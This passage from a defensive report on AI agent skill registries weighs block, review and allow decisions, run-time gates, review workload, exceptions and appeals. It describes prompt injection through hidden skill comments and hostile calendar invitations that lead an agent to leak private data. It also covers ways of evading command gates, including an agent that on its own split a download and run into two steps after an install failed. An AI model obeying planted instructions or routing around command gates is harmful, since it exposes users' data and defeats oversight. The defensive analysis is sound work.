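A registry can't estimate every cost for every skill, but four properties of a threat class largely determine whether to block, review or allow a skill. Evidence of intent raises *p*. Irreversible damage raises *L*, and limits at run time lower it. A reviewer's ability to determine whether the threat is real raises *s*. The following table derives a default action for each class from these properties.

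| Class | Evidence of intent | Can someone undo the damage? | Do run-time limits contain it? | Can a reviewer settle it? | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden hostile instructions, credential theft or a confirmed hijacked package | Strong | Often not | Partly | Usually | Block |
| Package name that resembles another | Weak | Often not | Partly | Yes, from its publisher and history | Review |
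| Code or instructions fetched at run time without a hash | None either way | Often not | Partly | Only for today's content | Hold until the author bundles or hashes the content |
| User's secret exposed to the model or logs | Weak | Usually, by revoking it early | Partly | Yes | Review, then allow once fixed |
| Suspected flaw in the skill's own code | Weak | Depends on the skill's access | Partly | Usually | Review, then allow once fixed |
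| Ability to move money | None | Often not | Mostly, if the user approves each payment | Yes, for the code | Review, and require approval of payments |
| Reading strangers' content with private data and network access | None | Not after data has left | Mostly, with a narrow token and network limits | No, because the content arrives later | Allow only with limits |
| Reading outside content without private data | None | Usually | Mostly | Rarely necessary | Allow |
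| Known flaw in a dependency, with no sign that input reaches it | None | Depends on the flaw | Partly | Yes, but seldom worth the time | Allow and ask for an upgrade |
| Unpinned package | None | Depends on the package | Partly | Not for later versions | Allow if widely used, review if obscure |

Remote instructions and content from strangers get different actions, even though a reviewer can't determine whether either is safe. A skill's author can usually put the instructions in the package without losing anything, but a calendar or email skill has to read what strangers send. Blocking every skill that reads strangers' content would block most of the useful ones.

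ClawHub already applies the reviewability test in one case. According to OpenClaw, A.I.G version 0.2.1 can't inspect packaged Python bytecode, which is compiled code that is hard for people to read. ClawHub therefore rejects any skill that contains such files until Tencent releases a fix. A wrong block does little harm because an honest author can publish the readable source instead.

### How far run-time limits can be trusted

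Limits make it safer to allow risky skills, but they have gaps. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) tested a gate that checks every command just before the agent runs it. The test used skills that ClawHub's scanners and its own review had all cleared, but whose instructions included a high-risk action such as downloading and running a script. In 23 of 53 cases the agent tried such an action, and the gate held or blocked all 23.

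Taneja and Weber work for the company that makes the gate, but they report where it fails. Across eight ways of disguising commands, it recognised an average of only 52%. It missed all three cases in which one command downloaded a script and a later command ran it, because it judges each command separately. In another of their experiments, an honest agent switched to this two-step method by itself after the original installation command failed.

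A list of approved network addresses has a different weakness, since stolen data may go to an approved address. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) includes such transfers in its tests of run-time defences. In the calendar example, a hostile invitation could contain instructions for the agent to create an event, paste private data into it and invite the attacker. All of that traffic would go to the legitimate calendar service. A read-only calendar token would prevent this.

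Approval prompts are most useful for irreversible actions. Anthropic requires connector developers to mark tools that modify or delete data, and Claude always asks before using a tool marked as destructive. However, a dishonest developer could leave out the mark.

### The calendar skill at the gate

The registry should block Version B immediately because its hidden comment has no innocent use and stolen files can't be recovered. It should also check the author's other skills and earlier versions of this one. An attacker may have taken over an honest author's account, so banning the account can wait until someone has investigated.

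Version A needs review. Before approving it, the reviewer would probably ask the author to move the access token out of the shell command, pin the package and deliver new instructions as registry updates instead of weekly downloads. The skill will still read strangers' invitations, so a company should give it a read-only token and restrict its network access to the calendar service. If these steps cut the possible loss to $1,000 and the chance of harm to 1%, the rule would allow the skill.

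Existing policies handle version A less consistently. Its worst finding under Snyk's taxonomy is High, so a marketplace that held only versions with Critical findings would publish it without review. NVIDIA's policy would block it until someone fixed or accepted the High finding. Anthropic's directory would reject it because of the weekly download.

### How many reviewers a registry needs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that people were publishing several hundred new skills a day by early February 2026. Koi's two counts of ClawHub that month give a net increase of about 520 a day, so 500 is a reasonable figure for an estimate. The table applies the shares from Snyk's scan to that figure and assumes each review takes 15 to 30 minutes.

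| Skills sent to review | Skills a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a Critical finding | 67 | 17–34 |
| Those with any finding | 184 | 46–92 |
| All new skills | 500 | 125–250 |

Holding only skills with Critical findings would send 67 skills a day to review, enough to occupy two to four people for eight hours a day, seven days a week. About ten of those skills would be malicious if Snyk's ratio held. A registry with one reviewer would clear 16 to 32 a day, so its backlog would grow by at least 35 a day. It would soon have to release skills unreviewed or leave honest authors waiting for weeks.

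A more accurate scanner would help most. SkillGate flagged 76.9% of malicious skills and 1.13% of harmless ones in its authors' test. If 1.9% of the 500 new skills each day were malicious, it would flag about 13 skills and miss about two malicious ones. Reviewing the flagged skills would take 3 to 6.5 hours a day. The real results would probably be worse, because the test used hand-made attacks and assumed attackers didn't know about the scanner.

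A registry can also check skills in stages. In *SkillSieve* (2026), a first layer that takes little compute clears about 86% of skills, which would leave about 70 of the 500 for language models to examine. Several models then vote on the high-risk cases. A registry could also reserve human review for cases where the models disagree.

However, a later stage can clear a skill that an earlier one had correctly flagged, as happened in the comparison of six detectors. *ClawSentry* (2026) avoids this by not letting a model erase high-severity findings from fixed rules. Only unsettled cases go to the model. But false alarms from those rules also stand, so this works best with a few precise rules.

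Reviewers can save more time by grouping skills made from the same template, because once they confirm that one is malicious, they can deal with the others in minutes. They should sort the remaining queue by the expected benefit of a review, *psL*, rather than by severity. A skill with a 2% chance of causing a $100,000 loss should come before one with a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 loss, even if the scanner rates the second as more severe.

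### Exceptions

Any strict gate needs exceptions because some good tools will always look dangerous. An exception should cover one exact version of a tool and record who accepted the risk and when the exception expires.

Anthropic's scanning for Enterprise plan customers meets part of this standard. According to Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, an uploaded skill gets a pass, a warning or a fail, and a fail blocks it. Only an owner or someone with the right permission can choose "Allow anyway". This covers only that version, and Anthropic scans the next one. But it also removes the warning for everyone with access to the skill, so colleagues may not learn that someone accepted a risk for them.

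DefenseClaw can grant exceptions by signer. In Cisco's example, the gate accepts any file the company's security team has signed, as long as its findings are rated no higher than High. The exception saves time, but it also covers every future file with that signature, and a signature doesn't show that the signer read the finding. Switching off a noisy rule is even broader, because it exempts every skill from that check.

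A gate might exempt an action from review after ten clean approvals, which is the default in Taneja and Weber's own product. They point out that ten successes are weak evidence. An action that goes wrong 25.9% of the time would still produce ten clean results in a row 5% of the time (0.741^10 ≈ 0.05). By the same arithmetic, ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 clean results. Irreversible actions, such as deleting data, should probably always require approval.

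### Appeals

Blocked authors need a way to correct mistakes. If a version is named as malicious, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells its author to download the scan results, fix the skill and upload it under a new version number. ClawHub can lift a hold after confirming a false positive, and it has a separate appeal form for people locked out of their accounts. An earlier policy, OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, also let owners request a new scan.

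Detailed scan results help honest developers, but they also show attackers what to change. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* prohibits repeatedly uploading blocked content without fixing the underlying problem, but a clever attacker will change something each time. A registry could reduce this risk by having a person compare the new version with the blocked one whenever there was strong evidence that the blocked one was malicious.

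If a scanner wrongly flags a skill, its author has nothing to fix before uploading it again. Anthropic's Enterprise scanner always gives an unchanged file the same result, so the author must either rewrite harmless text or find an administrator willing to allow the skill. Appeals should go to someone who can overrule the scanner, and the registry should use confirmed mistakes to correct the rules that caused them.

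Penalizing an account requires stronger evidence than holding one skill, because the penalty affects everything the publisher has released. ClawHub checks publishers for signs of abuse every day and can act automatically if the signs persist after a warning. It excludes lower-confidence signals from this process.

### Checking again after approval

An approval should apply to a fingerprint of the whole package, so that any changed file triggers a new scan. Updates are too common for a full review each time, so reviewers can read just the differences from the approved version, as long as the comparison shows any new outside addresses and dependencies.

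Old skills also need another check when the scanner improves. When OpenClaw introduced VirusTotal scanning, it promised to scan all active skills daily. But in Palo Alto Networks' product, a changed rule affects only later scans, and Anthropic's Enterprise scanner doesn't check skills that were already in the organisation when scanning began. An administrator who adds a rule after an attack may wrongly assume the skills already installed have passed it.

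MCP servers are harder to recheck because their operators can change them without sending anyone a new file. Red Hat (2026) notes that a change in what a server returns involves no commit or review. OpenAI requires plugin developers to upload a new package when they change a skill, but changes to an MCP server can go live once they pass automated checks. A company can record a server's tool descriptions and hold the server if they change, but this won't reveal changes to the code behind them, so approving a remote server largely means trusting whoever runs it.

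### Registries, companies and individuals

A registry's review protects everyone who later installs the skill. With 100 users, the possible loss and the cost of a wrong block both grow a hundredfold, but the review still costs $25. In the illustrative example, review would then be the cheapest action when the chance of harm is between 0.003% and 16.6%. Registries should therefore do most of the reviewing and start with popular skills. They can also check publishers' identities. OpenAI rejects plugins from unverified people or businesses, which makes it harder to impersonate a known company.

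But a registry can't know what every user permits. Taneja and Weber found 705 ClawHub skills that had passed every check but contained instructions for actions that many companies forbid, mostly downloading a script and immediately running it. Of these, 506 came from one publisher and used the same ordinary installer. A manual check of 100 of the 705 confirmed such an instruction in 92, and none of those showed signs of malice. ClawHub's rules prohibit such installers only when they lack "clear reviewability", a term the rules don't define. A bank could reasonably block all 705 skills, while a two-person start-up could reasonably allow them.

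Companies should therefore add their own check after the registry's. They know which data an agent can reach, and they can limit its network access and the permissions its tokens grant. A strict policy for outside skills is less disruptive if employees can choose from an internal list of approved ones.

Individuals rarely have the time or expertise for a useful review. If a skill would save someone only $20 of effort, a $25 review is never worthwhile, and under the illustrative loss, installing the skill without one makes sense only if the chance of harm is below 0.2%. For a skill they really need, they can choose a publisher they already trust, run the agent without access to important accounts and keep approval prompts switched on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against relying on popularity, because they saw malicious skills with significant download counts.
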